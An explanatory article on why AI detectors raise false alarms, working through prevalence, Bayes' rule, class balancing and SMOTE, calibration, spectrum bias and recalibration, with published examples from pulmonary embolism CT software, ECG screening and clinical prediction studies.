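# How the Mix of Training Cases Causes False Positives in AI Diagnosis and Risk Classification

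## What a detector's false alarms depend on

An AI detector is a model that sorts cases into positive and negative. The cases may be CT scans with or without a blood clot, heart tracings with or without signs of a disease, or harmful and harmless requests to a chatbot. Developers usually make a detector by fitting a model to a collection of cases whose answers they know. The collection's case mix is how many cases are positive, how severe those are, and what kinds of negative cases it includes. A false positive, or false alarm, is a negative case that the detector flags as positive.

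CINA-iPE, a program from the French company Avicenna.AI, searches CT scans for incidental pulmonary embolism, a clot in the arteries of the lung that turns up on a scan made for some other reason. It alerts a radiologist when it finds a suspected one. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared it in March 2024 after a study of 381 scans, 181 with an embolism and 200 without. *Deep learning-based algorithm for automatic detection of incidental pulmonary embolism* (Farzaneh, Junn and colleagues, 2025) reports that the program flagged 159 of the scans with an embolism and 16 of those without, so 159 of its 175 alerts, or 91%, were right.

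*Contribution of an Artificial Intelligence Tool in the Detection of Incidental Pulmonary Embolism* (Ammari, Orfali Camez and colleagues, 2024) reports a test of the program on the routine follow-up scans of 3,049 patients at Gustave Roussy, a French cancer centre. Of these patients, 39 (1.3%) had an embolism. The first version of the program caught all 39, but 194 of its 233 alerts, about five in six, were false.

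The program's false alarm rate was slightly better at Gustave Roussy than in its study. It flagged 6.4% of the scans without an embolism at the hospital, compared with 8% in the study, but the hospital had 3,010 such scans and the study had 200. The two versions of the program may not be identical, since Ammari and colleagues describe training on 7,630 scans and the FDA's summary describes 5,429. When a detector raises too many false alarms, how much of the excess comes from the cases it learned from, and how much from the rarity of what it looks for, faulty labels, or the choice of alarm threshold?

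### The measures, on one example

The standard measures come from research on medical tests. *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* (Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin, 2016) defines most of them. The 381 scans can illustrate all the measures.

Sensitivity is the share of scans with an embolism that the detector flags, 159 of 181, or 87.8%. Specificity is the share of scans without one that it leaves unflagged, 184 of 200, or 92.0%. The false-positive rate is the remaining 16 of 200, or 8.0%. Precision, which doctors call positive predictive value, is the share of flagged scans that do have an embolism, 159 of 175. Sensitivity and specificity are each calculated within one group of scans, but precision combines both groups, so it changes when their proportions change.

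The likelihood ratio of an alert is the sensitivity divided by the false-positive rate. Here it is 0.878/0.080, or about 11, so an alert is about 11 times as likely on a scan with an embolism as on a scan without one.

A detector normally gives each case a score and flags those that score at or above a decision threshold. Lowering the threshold raises sensitivity and lowers specificity. The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) summarizes performance across all thresholds. It is the probability that a randomly chosen scan with an embolism scores higher than a randomly chosen scan without one, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is a perfect ranking. Because it always compares one positive with one negative, the AUROC does not depend on prevalence (the share of cases that are truly positive).

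Calibration is agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. If a calibrated model gives each of a hundred scans a 20% probability of embolism, about twenty of them contain one. A model can rank cases well and be badly calibrated, or the reverse, as *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024) points out. For example, halving every probability from a well-calibrated model leaves the ranking, and therefore the AUROC, unchanged, but makes the probabilities too low.

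### Bayes' rule and the base rate

Prevalence and test evidence combine most simply in odds. A probability p corresponds to odds of p/(1 − p), so 50% is odds of 1 to 1 and 2% is odds of 1 to 49. Bayes' rule then reads:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds come from the prevalence. The posterior odds are the odds that a flagged case is truly positive, which is precision expressed as odds.

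A detector with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity has a likelihood ratio of 0.90/0.10 = 9. At 50% prevalence, the prior odds are 1 to 1, so the posterior odds are 9 to 1 and precision is 0.90. At 2% prevalence, the prior odds are 1 to 49, so the posterior odds are 9 to 49 and precision is 9/58, or about 0.16. Among 1,000 cases at 2% prevalence, the detector flags 18 of the 20 positives and 98 of the 980 negatives, so 18 of its 116 flags are correct, again about 0.16. To raise precision to one half at this prevalence without losing sensitivity, the detector would need a likelihood ratio of 49, which requires a specificity of about 98.2%.

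Gustave Roussy could have predicted its low precision with the same calculation. The likelihood ratio of 11 from the 381 scans and prior odds of 39 to 3,010 give a precision of about 12%. The study's 95% confidence interval for specificity, 87.3% to 95.4%, gives a range of 8% to 20%, and the hospital's actual precision was 16.7%. The enriched study, which had far more positives than ordinary practice, had therefore measured the false-positive rate reasonably well, but its 91% precision could not be applied to the hospital's patients.

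A study with hardly any negatives is in a much worse position, because it cannot measure the false-positive rate at all. Huang, Wan and Ou (2026), in *Prevalence Determines Precision*, document a case from finance. Their detector scanned stock-index futures prices for the sudden moves that follow economic announcements, and official calendars showed afterwards which detections were real. They ran it on three pools of candidate dates:

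- On the Federal Reserve's own meeting dates, where every candidate was a real event, all 126 detections were correct.
- On the first Fridays of the month, where 82% were real, 11 of 122 detections were false.
- On business days 6 to 16 of each month, where 10.5% were real, 487 of 596 were false.

The measured precision in the third pool was 0.183. Bayes' rule predicts 0.177 when given the correct false-positive rate, while averaging the precision of the first two pools predicts 0.955.

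That false-positive rate was 36%, and it came from a bug. The detector was supposed to fire on moves of more than ten standard deviations, but it compared a two-minute move with the standard deviation of a one-second move without scaling for the difference in duration. The actual threshold was therefore about 0.9 standard deviations. Testing on the Federal Reserve's dates could not have revealed the bug, because there were no negatives to misfire on. Huang and colleagues conclude that validation at high prevalence is close to no evidence about performance at low prevalence. This is right for a pool of nearly all positives but too strong for a study like the one behind CINA-iPE, which had 200 negatives.

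### Why many false alarms can be a deliberate choice

A precision of 17% sounds like failure, but whether it is one depends on what the errors cost. Rousson and Zumbrunn (2011), in *Decision curve analysis revisited*, derive the rule. Let p be the probability that a case is positive, let the benefit be what one gains by acting on a true positive, and let the harm be what one loses by acting on a true negative. Acting pays on average when p × benefit exceeds (1 − p) × harm. Rearranged, this means: flag the case when

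p > harm / (harm + benefit)

If catching a disease is worth nineteen times the harm of an unnecessary treatment, a doctor should treat patients whose risk is above 1/20, or 5%. *The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests* interprets a 5% threshold this way. Under that rule, treating a group of patients with a 6% risk is correct, even though 94 in every hundred of them turn out to be healthy.

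At Gustave Roussy there were about five false alerts for each true one, so the alerts as a whole were worthwhile if the benefit of finding an embolism was more than five times the burden of an unnecessary check. That condition seems easily met, because an embolism can kill and the FDA cleared the program only for putting urgent scans first in the queue, so a radiologist reads every scan anyway. But five to one is an average, so the alerts with the lowest scores will have had worse odds, and some of them may not have been worthwhile. Ammari and colleagues thought the burden was too high and warned of burnout among physicians. After the developers revised the program with different data sets for training and testing, false alerts fell from 194 to 68, and the program missed one known embolism. Ammari and colleagues do not separate the effect of the new data from that of any change in threshold.

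A detector can also have high precision when prevalence is low. O'Herlihy, Gorman and colleagues (2026), in *Incidental pulmonary embolism detection on routine contrast-enhanced computed tomography*, studied Aidoc's competing product at a Dublin hospital where embolisms were even rarer. It raised 27 alerts on 4,344 scans, of which 21 were correct, and missed 11 of the 32 embolisms.

| Setting | Prevalence | Sensitivity | Specificity | Precision |
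|---|---|---|---|---|
| CINA-iPE, study for clearance (Farzaneh and colleagues) | 47.5% | 87.8% | 92.0% | 91% |
| CINA-iPE in use, first version (Ammari and colleagues) | 1.3% | 100% | 93.6% | 16.7% |
| CINA-iPE in use, revised version (Ammari and colleagues) | 1.2% | 97.3% | 97.7% | 34.6% |
| Aidoc in use (O'Herlihy and colleagues) | 0.7% | 65.6% | 99.9% | 77.8% |

The table covers different products, patients and scan types, so it cannot show how changing the threshold would affect a single program. Cleveland Clinic's *AI-Enhanced ECG Analysis Shows Strong Accuracy in Detecting Hypertrophic Cardiomyopathy* gives results at three thresholds for a Viz.ai algorithm that looks for a disease in which the heart muscle thickens. The clinic ran it on the first electrocardiograms of 45,873 consecutive patients. At a threshold of 0.95, sensitivity was 50% and specificity was 99.6%. At 0.90, sensitivity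 was 80% and specificity was 99.1%. At 0.85, sensitivity was 100%, which the study design guaranteed, and specificity was 98.4%. The algorithm flagged 1,265 patients at 0.85, of whom 691, or 54.6%, did not have the disease. The published rates imply that this share was roughly 40% at 0.95. The investigators suggest the higher threshold for people already at high risk, such as those with a family history, and the lower one for groups like young athletes, in whom a missed case can mean sudden death.

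These scores are also poorly calibrated. The clinic's account calls them probabilities, but only 45% of patients who scored 0.85 or more had the disease. *Advanced Diagnosis of Hypertrophic Cardiomyopathy with AI-ECG* reported 94% precision for the same company's algorithm in an earlier sample of 230 patients and 174 controls. In Mount Sinai's *Calibration of AI Algorithm Scores Can Help Identify High-Risk Hypertrophic Cardiomyopathy Patients*, cardiologists checked the records of 1,522 patients whom the algorithm had flagged, out of nearly 71,000, and the researchers used the results to convert raw scores into local probabilities. A doctor can then say "about a 60 percent chance" instead of "high risk". The researchers advise against using the new figures to drop low-scoring patients from review.

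### Four sources of over-detection

Over-detection means flagging more negative cases than the intended use warrants. Precision falls as prevalence falls, even when the detector and its threshold are right, so a drop in precision does not prove over-detection. Over-detection has four sources, which need different remedies and often occur together.

One cause of false alarms is a wrong implied prevalence. A model's output probabilities assume some share of positives, which may come from its training data or, with a general-purpose model, from the prompt. If half the training cases were positive, the model gives a case whose evidence has a likelihood ratio of 9 a 90% probability of being positive, but in a population with 2% prevalence the correct figure is 16%. A clinic that intends to act only above 50% will then act on this case and many like it. The model can still rank cases correctly,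 so the AUROC, which measures only ranking, doesn't show the error. If only the prevalence has changed, a short formula corrects the probabilities.

Negative cases unlike those in training are harder to correct for, because they make the likelihood ratio itself wrong. *Preventing dataset shift from breaking machine-learning biomarkers* (Dockès, Varoquaux and Poline, 2021) gives the example of a 2017 contest to predict lung cancer from CT scans. The scans came from smokers who had not recently had pneumonia or similar illnesses. In an ordinary hospital, the winning model would also be used on patients with other lung diseases, and could mistake features of those diseases for cancer. Specificity measured in such a selected group is misleading for the same reason, an error known as spectrum bias.

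The false alarms in the two hospital studies were concentrated among look-alikes. At Gustave Roussy, image artefacts accounted for 80 of the 194 false alarms and lymph nodes for 21. At Cleveland Clinic, the wrongly flagged patients had conditions such as aortic stenosis and high blood pressure, which can also thicken the heart muscle. This is only suggestive evidence that the mix of training cases caused the false alarms, because any detector errs most on the hardest cases, even one trained on plenty of them. In the 381-scan study, half of the 16 false positives were complex scans on which the expert radiologists had disagreed.

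Distorted labels affect both the training of a detector and the measurement of its errors. At Gustave Roussy, two radiologists reviewed every alert, but nobody routinely rechecked the scans that the program had not flagged. An embolism that both the program and the original reader missed therefore counts as a true negative, and the sensitivity of 100% measures only agreement with the readers. This distortion is called verification bias, and it occurs when the chance of a confirmed label depends on the test result or on suspicion of disease. A model trained on such labels learns the distortion too.

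The remaining source of false alarms is a low threshold. It counts as over-detection only when the harm of missing cases does not justify the extra false alarms, as when a developer has carried the threshold over from another use or a bug has lowered it, as happened in the futures detector. If a hospital has weighed missed cases against false alarms and wants the extra alerts, changing the training data to remove them would undo that choice.

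Overdiagnosis, unlike a false alarm, means finding real disease that would never have caused harm, so these alerts are true positives and raise the measured precision. In Dublin, the share of scans with a reported incidental embolism rose from 0.35% to 0.63% after the hospital introduced the software, and nearly all the growth was in the smaller, segmental arteries. Over the whole study, doctors immediately changed treatment in 77% of the patients with such a finding, mostly by starting or increasing blood thinners. It is uncertain whether the additional patients needed this change. O'Herlihy and colleagues cite follow-up of embolisms that radiologists had overlooked. Most shrank or vanished without treatment, but in almost a quarter of the patients the clot grew or a new one appeared.

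## Training sets with too many positive cases

A detector trained on too many positive cases overestimates the probability that later cases are positive. *Bayesian analysis of the prevalence bias* (Le Folgoc, Baltatzis and colleagues, 2021) demonstrates this with lung nodules, small growths on a CT scan that are occasionally cancer. The data contained 357 malignant and 322 benign nodules. A small neural network learned to estimate the probability of malignancy from seven facts, including the patient's age and smoking habits and the nodule's diameter. It was correct for about 75% of the nodules, with a similar error rate in both groups, so it classified roughly one benign nodule in four as malignant. In a screening programme where one nodule in a hundred is malignant, using it would mean recalling almost one person in four for further tests.

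### Why developers add positives

People who build training sets often have little choice but to include too many positive cases. If one nodule in a hundred is malignant, a representative sample containing 357 malignant nodules would need about 35,700 nodules, each with a confirmed diagnosis. Collecting confirmed cancers and a similar number of benign nodules is far cheaper. Le Folgoc and colleagues note that clinicians may assemble such balanced sets by hand and leave out cases they consider trivial or ambiguous. This selection changes what the cases look like as well as their proportions, and the formula below cannot correct for the change in what they look like.

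Other developers start with a representative sample and balance it afterwards, because they fear the model will otherwise label every case negative. Such a model can still have high accuracy. *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (Intharah, Makjaroen and colleagues, 2026) describes a mammography data set on which a decision tree was about 97% accurate, while labelling every case negative was 97.68% accurate. Models can behave this way. *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models* (van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues, 2022) reports a simulation in which 1% of patients had the disease or event being predicted. Logistic regression, a standard method that adds up weighted features to get a probability, typically flagged nobody at a threshold of 0.5, with a median sensitivity of 0% and a median specificity of 100%.

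van den Goorbergh and colleagues blame the threshold for this, and they are right. When the average risk is 1%, hardly anyone has a risk above 50%, and a model that gives its highest-risk patients a probability of 10% may be perfectly accurate. A doctor who would act at 10% needs a threshold of 10%, and the training data can stay as they are.

### How balancing works

Suppose a training set has 100 positives and 1,900 negatives. Random undersampling discards 1,800 of the negatives, leaving 100 cases of each kind. Random oversampling keeps all the negatives and draws positives with replacement until there are 1,900 of them, so each positive appears 19 times on average. Class weighting leaves the data unchanged and counts each error on a positive 19 times as heavily during training.

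SMOTE, the synthetic minority oversampling technique, invents new positives. It takes a real positive x_i, picks one of the five positives most similar to it, x_j, and places a new case at a random point on the line between them:

x_new = x_i + λ(x_j − x_i), with λ drawn evenly between 0 and 1

If one patient is 50 years old with a 40 mm tumour, the other is 60 with an 80 mm tumour, and λ is 0.25, the new patient is 52.5 years old with a 50 mm tumour. The technique dates from 2002. Intharah and colleagues counted 34,416 works that cite the original paper, more than 5,000 of them from 2025.

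From a random sample of 300 applications, they also estimated that 37% resample the whole data set before splitting it into training and test cases. This is a serious mistake when the aim is to estimate risk. The test cases are then balanced too, so a model whose probabilities are far too high for real patients can look well calibrated. Copies or near-copies of the test cases may also end up in the training set.

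### The size of the shift

Bayes' rule gives the size of the error. Write π for prevalence and logit p for the log odds, ln(p/(1 − p)). Let LR(x) be the likelihood ratio of a case's features x. Because posterior odds are prior odds times the likelihood ratio, a model that is well calibrated for its training cases satisfies

logit p_train(x) = logit π_train + ln LR(x)

and the correct probability in use satisfies

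logit p_use(x) = logit π_use + ln LR(x)

If positives and negatives each keep their own appearance, LR(x) is the same in both lines. Subtracting one from the other removes it:

logit p_use(x) = logit p_train(x) + logit π_use − logit π_train

The correction is therefore the same constant for every case. For a model trained on 50% positives and used at 2% prevalence, logit π_train is 0 and logit π_use is ln(1/49), or about −3.89. This is equivalent to dividing the odds by 49, which turns a score of 0.90 into about 0.155, rounded to 16% in the earlier example.

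| Score after training at 50% | Correct probability at 2% |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.02 |
| 0.72 | 0.05 |
| 0.90 | 0.155 |
| 0.98 | 0.50 |
| 0.99 | 0.67 |

A case needs a score of 0.98 before it is as likely to be positive as negative. A developer who leaves the threshold at 0.5 in effect flags everyone whose risk is at least 2%. By the rule for choosing thresholds, that makes sense only if catching a positive does 49 times as much good as a false alarm does harm. For a disease with a prevalence of one in a thousand, it would have to do 999 times as much. Balancing the training set and keeping the threshold at 0.5 therefore makes the trade-off between missed cases and false alarms depend on how rare the disease is, when it should depend on the consequences of each error.

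Dockès and colleagues call this situation prior probability shift. They say that it arises most often from case-control sampling and rebalancing, and that it can be corrected without retraining. They add that the correction may matter little when the classes are well separated. If nearly every positive scores above 0.999 and nearly every negative below 0.001, dividing the odds by 49 moves few cases across a threshold of 0.5.

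### Clinical models before and after balancing

Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues (2026), in *Tipping the Balance*, measured the effect on ten clinical data sets with 605,842 patients. The tasks included finding undiagnosed diabetes and predicting death in intensive care, and the rarer outcome made up between 1.9% and 34.9% of cases. They trained each model separately on the original data and on three versions with equal numbers of positives and negatives, made by undersampling, oversampling and SMOTE. They then tested all four resulting models on unseen cases with the original proportions.

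Balancing the training set barely changed how well the models ranked patients by risk, but it made the predicted probabilities much less accurate. AUROC fell by 0.002 with oversampling, 0.01 with SMOTE and 0.004 with undersampling, though the undersampling difference could be due to chance. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 or 0), so lower is better. It rose by between 0.029 and 0.080, depending on the method. In one data set, where 11.1% of patients had coronary artery disease, logistic regression had a Brier score of 0.089 without balancing and about 0.20 with it. Giving every patient a risk of 11.1% would have scored 0.099.

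These results can also be used to test the formula. The calibration intercept is the constant added to a model's log odds to bring its predictions into line with the actual outcomes. Under the formula, this constant should equal logit π_use for a model trained on 50% positives. The table compares this predicted value with the intercepts that Andersen and colleagues report.

| Task and model | Share with the outcome | Formula | Undersampling | Oversampling | SMOTE |
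|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coronary artery disease, logistic regression | 11.1% | −2.08 | −2.12 | −2.08 | −2.05 |
| Self-reported diabetes, neural network | 13.9% | −1.82 | −1.83 | −1.71 | −1.47 |
| Undiagnosed diabetes, boosted trees | 4.0% | −3.18 | −3.42 | −3.27 | −1.81 |
| Death within 48 hours in intensive care, boosted trees | 4.6% | −3.03 | −3.16 | −0.91 | −0.36 |
| Survival of sepsis, boosted trees | 92.6% | 2.53 | 2.54 | 2.53 | 2.54 |

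Undersampling follows the formula closely, with an intercept within 0.35 of the predicted value in 12 of the study's 15 models. The sepsis row has the opposite sign because the outcome there is survival, which is more common than death. Balancing pushes probabilities towards 50%, which lowers them when the outcome is common, so it made survival look too unlikely.

Oversampling and SMOTE shifted the probabilities from logistic regression about as much as the formula predicted, but shifted those from some tree-based models much less. A likely reason is that a flexible model can learn the repeated or synthetic positives almost individually. It then gives very high probabilities to patients who closely resemble those cases and leaves most other patients' scores nearly unchanged.

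Two simulation studies had already found the same pattern. Van den Goorbergh and colleagues ran logistic regression through 24 scenarios, 2,000 times each, varying the size of the training set, the number of features and the share of positives. Without balancing, the median calibration intercepts were all close to zero. With balancing, they were −0.7 or lower at 30% positives, −2.1 or lower at 10%, and −4.5 or lower at 1%. The formula gives −0.85, −2.20 and −4.60 for these shares. Balancing never raised the median AUROC. Undersampling often lowered it, especially when positives were rare, because it discards data. With 2,500 training cases and 1% positives, about 50 cases remain.

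*The harms of class imbalance corrections for machine learning based prediction models* (Carriero, Luijken and colleagues, 2024) extended the test to six learning algorithms, including random forests, which average many decision trees, and support vector machines, which separate the classes with a boundary. Two of the six balance the data internally. Before recalibration, no form of balancing improved average calibration in any of the 18 scenarios, and balancing nearly always led to overestimated risk. One combination, a random forest with oversampling, stayed well calibrated in the simulations, but when the researchers predicted deaths among real intensive-care patients, every balanced model overestimated the risk.

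Some developers have followed the advice. Only 6.56% of the training cases for *IHIT-BED*, a model that looks for bacteria in the blood of emergency patients, were positive. Its developers left the data unbalanced, citing reports that balancing harms calibration.

### Whether the damage can be repaired

Carriero and colleagues found that subtracting a constant from the log odds often failed to correct models trained on balanced data, because balancing can do more than add a constant. They estimated the constant by comparing predictions with actual outcomes in the test data. Subtracting it shifts all the log odds equally, so it corrected the average risk but left the models' calibration slopes unchanged. The slope measures whether probabilities are too extreme. It is 1 for a well-calibrated model, and a slope of 0.25 means that the log odds are spread four times too widely. With 2% positives,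 the slope of a boosted-tree model (XGBoost) was 0.84 without balancing, 0.25 after oversampling and 0.22 after SMOTE.

Liu (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Resampling*, reached a more hopeful conclusion with two more flexible corrections. Platt scaling estimates a slope as well as a constant, and isotonic regression fits any curve that never decreases. Liu applied each to random forests and boosted trees trained on SMOTE data, using real cases held back from training. Across five public data sets, the average gap between predicted and observed frequencies was 0.052 without balancing and 0.061 with SMOTE. Platt scaling reduced the SMOTE gap to 0.021, and isotonic regression reduced it to 0.025.

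The two studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Carriero and colleagues show that adjusting only the average predicted risk is not enough, and Liu shows that adjusting both the average and the slope usually works. But Liu recalibrated only the SMOTE models, so the comparison does not show that SMOTE followed by recalibration beats recalibration alone. SMOTE had slightly improved how well the models ranked cases, raising AUROC from 0.850 to 0.867, but AUROC fell to 0.848 after Platt scaling, partly because recalibration used 30% of the training cases.

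Recalibration also improved a model in a hospital study of stroke patients who arrive late for treatment. *External validation of machine learning models for predicting prehospital delay* reports a Brier score of 0.180 for logistic regression with SMOTE and 0.122 without it. Recalibrating the SMOTE model on the second hospital's outcomes brought its score to 0.123, almost the same as leaving SMOTE out. Before recalibration, the SMOTE model had underestimated the risk of delay, as would be expected from balancing if delay was the more common outcome in the training data.

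The formula from the previous section needs no new labelled cases, but it did not help when Liu tested it on boosted trees with SMOTE. The average gap rose from 0.090 to 0.096, and on one census data set it rose from 0.035 to 0.082. Isotonic regression reduced the average gap to 0.026.

Liu hypothesizes that SMOTE breaks the assumption behind the formula. Undersampling removes negatives at random, so those that remain resemble those removed. SMOTE adds artificial positives, possibly where no real ones exist. Interpolating between a man and a woman, coded as 0 and 1, can produce a patient whose sex is 0.4, and interpolating between two and five pregnancies can give 3.7. The positives in the training set then no longer resemble positives in use, so LR(x) differs between the two and does not cancel. If a flexible model learns to recognize the artificial cases, its scores for real patients may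 hardly rise, and the full correction then makes their risks too low. The intensive-care row in the table above is consistent with this, since the SMOTE model needed a correction of −0.36 and the formula would have applied −3.03.

Liu did not retest the correction for undersampling, relying instead on its 2015 derivation by Dal Pozzolo and colleagues. The intercepts reported by Andersen and colleagues independently support it. However, on a data set with 34 positives among 2,417 cases, undersampling raised Liu's calibration gap from 0.008 to 0.395. Liu attributes this mostly to the small training set, about 50 cases, because another balanced sample of the same size did equally badly. But that sample also had the wrong prevalence, so the comparison does not show that size was the main cause. Prevalence alone could explain the result, since a balanced model that had learned nothing would give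 everyone a probability of about 0.5 and be off by 0.49.

Le Folgoc and colleagues argue that the correction belongs in training rather than in the output, because a model trained under a false prevalence may learn false associations between features and disease. Training normally maximizes the probability that the model gives to each correct answer. They divide this by the probability that the model would give to that answer without seeing the case's features, so training rewards only what the features add. This change could matter for a model too simple to fit the data well. For the models that Andersen and colleagues tested, the nearly constant AUROC suggests that balancing did little harm to the associations.

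### Estimating prevalence without labels

The correction needs π_use, the prevalence where the detector will be used. Medical records or epidemiological surveys may provide it. Otherwise, one can estimate it from the detector's output on unlabelled cases, as long as positive and negative cases still look as they did in training.

Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker described one way in 2002, in *Adjusting the outputs of a classifier to new a priori probabilities*. It is a form of expectation-maximisation, a procedure that alternates between guessing hidden labels and updating the estimates that depend on them:

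1. Start with the training prevalence as the estimate of π_use.
2. Correct every case's probability with the formula, using the current estimate.
3. Take the average of the corrected probabilities as the new estimate, and return to step 2 until it stops changing.

The detector with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity flags 116 of 1,000 cases at 2% prevalence. If it learned from balanced data and gives each flagged case a 90% probability and every other case 10%, the average probability is 19%, which becomes the new estimate of prevalence. Correcting the probabilities for a prevalence of 19% lowers their average to 10%. Repeating the correction with each new average gives 7%, then 5%, and the estimate eventually settles at 2%.

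Black-box shift estimation, which Lipton, Wang and Smola introduced in 2018 in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, reaches the answer in one step and does not need calibrated probabilities. The share of cases that a detector flags is sensitivity × π_use + false-positive rate × (1 − π_use). Sensitivity and the false-positive rate come from labelled test cases, and anyone can count the flags, so one can solve for the prevalence:

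π_use = (share flagged − false-positive rate) / (sensitivity − false-positive rate)

In the example, this is (0.116 − 0.10)/(0.90 − 0.10) = 0.02. With more than two classes, the same method requires solving a set of linear equations.

Both methods are unreliable when positives are rare, because nearly all the flags are then false alarms and the estimate depends on the difference between two similar numbers. With 1,000 cases, chance variation in the number of flags is enough to give the estimate a 95% range of about −0.5% to 4.5%. If the false-positive rate is 10% on the test cases but 12% in use, the estimate more than doubles, to 4.5%.

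The equation can fail badly, as it did for the embolism detector at Gustave Roussy, which flagged 7.6% of scans. The study for the detector's clearance found a false-positive rate of 8.0% and a sensitivity of 87.8%. With those figures, the equation gives an impossible prevalence of −0.4%. The actual prevalence was 1.3%. For a rare disease, a modest sample of cases with confirmed diagnoses is likely to give a better estimate of prevalence than a large number of unlabelled cases.

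### A workflow tested on 30 imaging tasks

*Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts* (Godau, Kalinowski and colleagues, 2023) combines these ideas into a procedure for hospitals that receive a finished model. The hospital first estimates the prevalence of each class among its own patients. It then recalibrates the model on the developers' labelled cases, weighting each class by its prevalence at the hospital divided by its prevalence among those cases. The recalibration adjusts the spread of the scores and a constant for each class, so it can correct the slope as well as the shift. Finally, the hospital rates the harm of each kind of error, chooses the classification with the lowest expected harm, and checks the result on its own patients.

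The workflow requires that the disease causes the appearance, as a tumour causes a shadow on a scan. This requirement matters because prevalence can also differ for reasons that change how the negative cases look. A town with fewer smokers has less lung cancer, and its residents without cancer also have healthier-looking lungs.

The researchers trained neural networks on 30 public tasks, including some with X-rays, MRI scans and endoscopy images. To simulate changes in prevalence, they drew test sets in which the most common class was up to ten times as frequent as the rarest. Calibration errors grew with the imbalance, even after temperature scaling, the most popular form of recalibration. This method divides all of a model's raw scores by the same number, so in a two-class task it can raise or lower a probability of 0.9 but never move it below 0.5. The weighted recalibration kept the calibration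 error close to zero throughout. In the 24 two-class tasks, where every error counted equally, it reduced wrong classifications by 25% on average. The benefit remained when the researchers added random errors to the prevalences.

This is good evidence that the correction works when its assumption holds. The test could not show how often the assumption holds, because drawing different numbers of images from the same collection guarantees that each class looks the same. A ratio of ten to one also means about 9% positives in a two-class task, whereas at Gustave Roussy scans without an embolism outnumbered those with one by 77 to 1, or about 1.3% positives.

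Few developers seem to make this adjustment. Godau and colleagues looked at 53 papers that used the same data sets and found only one that mentioned recalibration. About three quarters did not say how scores were turned into decisions, so their developers probably chose the class with the highest score.

### Why ranking hardly changes

A training set with the wrong prevalence shifts every case's log odds by the same constant, so the cases keep their order and the AUROC stays the same. The shift does change what a score of 0.9 means and how many cases pass a fixed threshold. The small changes in AUROC that researchers find come from side effects of balancing, such as lost data or artificial cases.

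Balancing the training data occasionally improves AUROC. In Carriero and colleagues' simulations with 2% positive cases, undersampling raised the AUROC of a support vector machine from 0.71 to 0.84. Plain logistic regression reached 0.84 on the unbalanced data, so balancing only made up for the support vector machine's poor performance with rare positives. Andersen and colleagues found one clear gain in AUROC, from 0.88 to 0.91, for a random forest that predicted low blood sugar in intensive care, but the model's Brier score worsened from 0.016 to 0.118.

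Balancing the training data barely changes how a model ranks patients by risk, so moving the threshold has nearly the same effect. Van den Goorbergh and colleagues showed this with data on 3,369 premenopausal women who had surgery for a tumour in or near an ovary, 20% of whom had a malignant tumour. With unbalanced training data and a threshold of 0.5, logistic regression had a sensitivity of 31% and a specificity of 96%. Sensitivity rose to between 69% and 75%, and specificity fell to between 74% and 78%, whether they lowered the threshold to 0.192, the share of malignant tumours in the training set, or balanced the data and kept the threshold at 0.5.

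The difference appears when a doctor takes the probabilities at face value. A doctor who refers patients for specialist surgery when their risk reaches 30% accepts a little over two unnecessary referrals for each necessary one. By this standard, the balanced models led to so many unnecessary referrals at thresholds of 30% or more that referring nobody would have been better.

Correcting the prevalence would fix those referrals, but it cannot help a detector distinguish a clot from a lymph node. The correction lowers the log odds of both by the same amount, so a lymph node that scored higher than a real clot before still scores higher afterwards.

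## Training sets without borderline and look-alike cases

A detector learns to separate positives from the negatives in its training set. If those negatives were all clearly healthy, it may not learn to tell a clot from a lymph node. Doctors encountered this problem with laboratory tests long before anyone trained neural networks on scans.

Carcinoembryonic antigen (CEA) is a protein that some tumours release into the blood. In 1969, researchers reported raised levels in 35 of 36 people with advanced cancer of the colon or rectum, and much lower levels in healthy people and in patients with various other conditions. CEA looked like a promising test for bowel cancer. Jaeschke, Guyatt and Sackett report in *Users' Guides to the Medical Literature* that the test's accuracy fell sharply when later studies included patients with earlier-stage cancers, other cancers or other bowel disorders. Doctors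 stopped using it for diagnosis and screening, and kept it only for monitoring patients already known to have the disease.

In 1978, Ransohoff and Feinstein observed that a study can misrepresent how a test performs in practice if it includes too narrow a range of people with or without the disease. They called this range the patient spectrum, and other researchers soon began to call the problem spectrum bias.

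### Where the errors concentrate

Many diseases are a matter of degree. Doctors diagnose diabetes when fasting blood glucose reaches 7.0 mmol/L. They classify aortic stenosis (a narrowing of the valve through which blood leaves the heart) as severe when blood flows through the valve at 4 metres per second or faster. A patient at 3.9 metres per second may count as a negative, even though their heart is almost indistinguishable from that of a patient at 4 who counts as a positive.

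Usher-Smith and colleagues point out that people close to the cut-off are the most likely to get a wrong result. Suppose a glucose test has random errors with a standard deviation of 0.3 mmol/L. A person whose true level is 6.9 will test at 7.0 or above about 37% of the time, while a person whose true level is 5.5 will almost never do so.

A simulation of two populations, each with a disease prevalence of 20%, shows how the number of people near the cut-off affects a test's accuracy. In the first population, the underlying trait followed a single bell curve, so many people were near the cut-off, and the test had a sensitivity of 85% and a specificity of 95%. In the second, the trait had two separate peaks, few people were near the cut-off, and sensitivity was 98% and specificity 99%. The false-positive rate was therefore five times as high in the first population as in the second. The two-peaked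 population resembles a study that recruits its patients from a hospital and its healthy controls from the community.

Related diseases produce false positives too, because few markers are specific to one disease. The heart releases B-type natriuretic peptide (BNP) when it is stretched, so blood levels rise in heart failure, but also in kidney failure and high blood pressure in the lungs. In a well-known study of breathless emergency patients, BNP had a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 76% for heart failure. Doctors were already fairly confident of the diagnosis for most of these patients. Among those whose diagnosis was uncertain, for whom a doctor most needs a test, sensitivity was still 88%, but specificity was only 55%.

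### One false-positive rate made of many

Suppose the negatives are of several kinds, such as healthy people, people with a related disease and people just below the cut-off. Let w_k be the share of all negatives that are of kind k, and let f_k be the share of that kind that the detector flags. Then:

false-positive rate = w_1 f_1 + w_2 f_2 + … + w_n f_n

Specificity is one minus this sum, so it changes when the weights change, even if the model and the appearance of each kind of negative stay the same.

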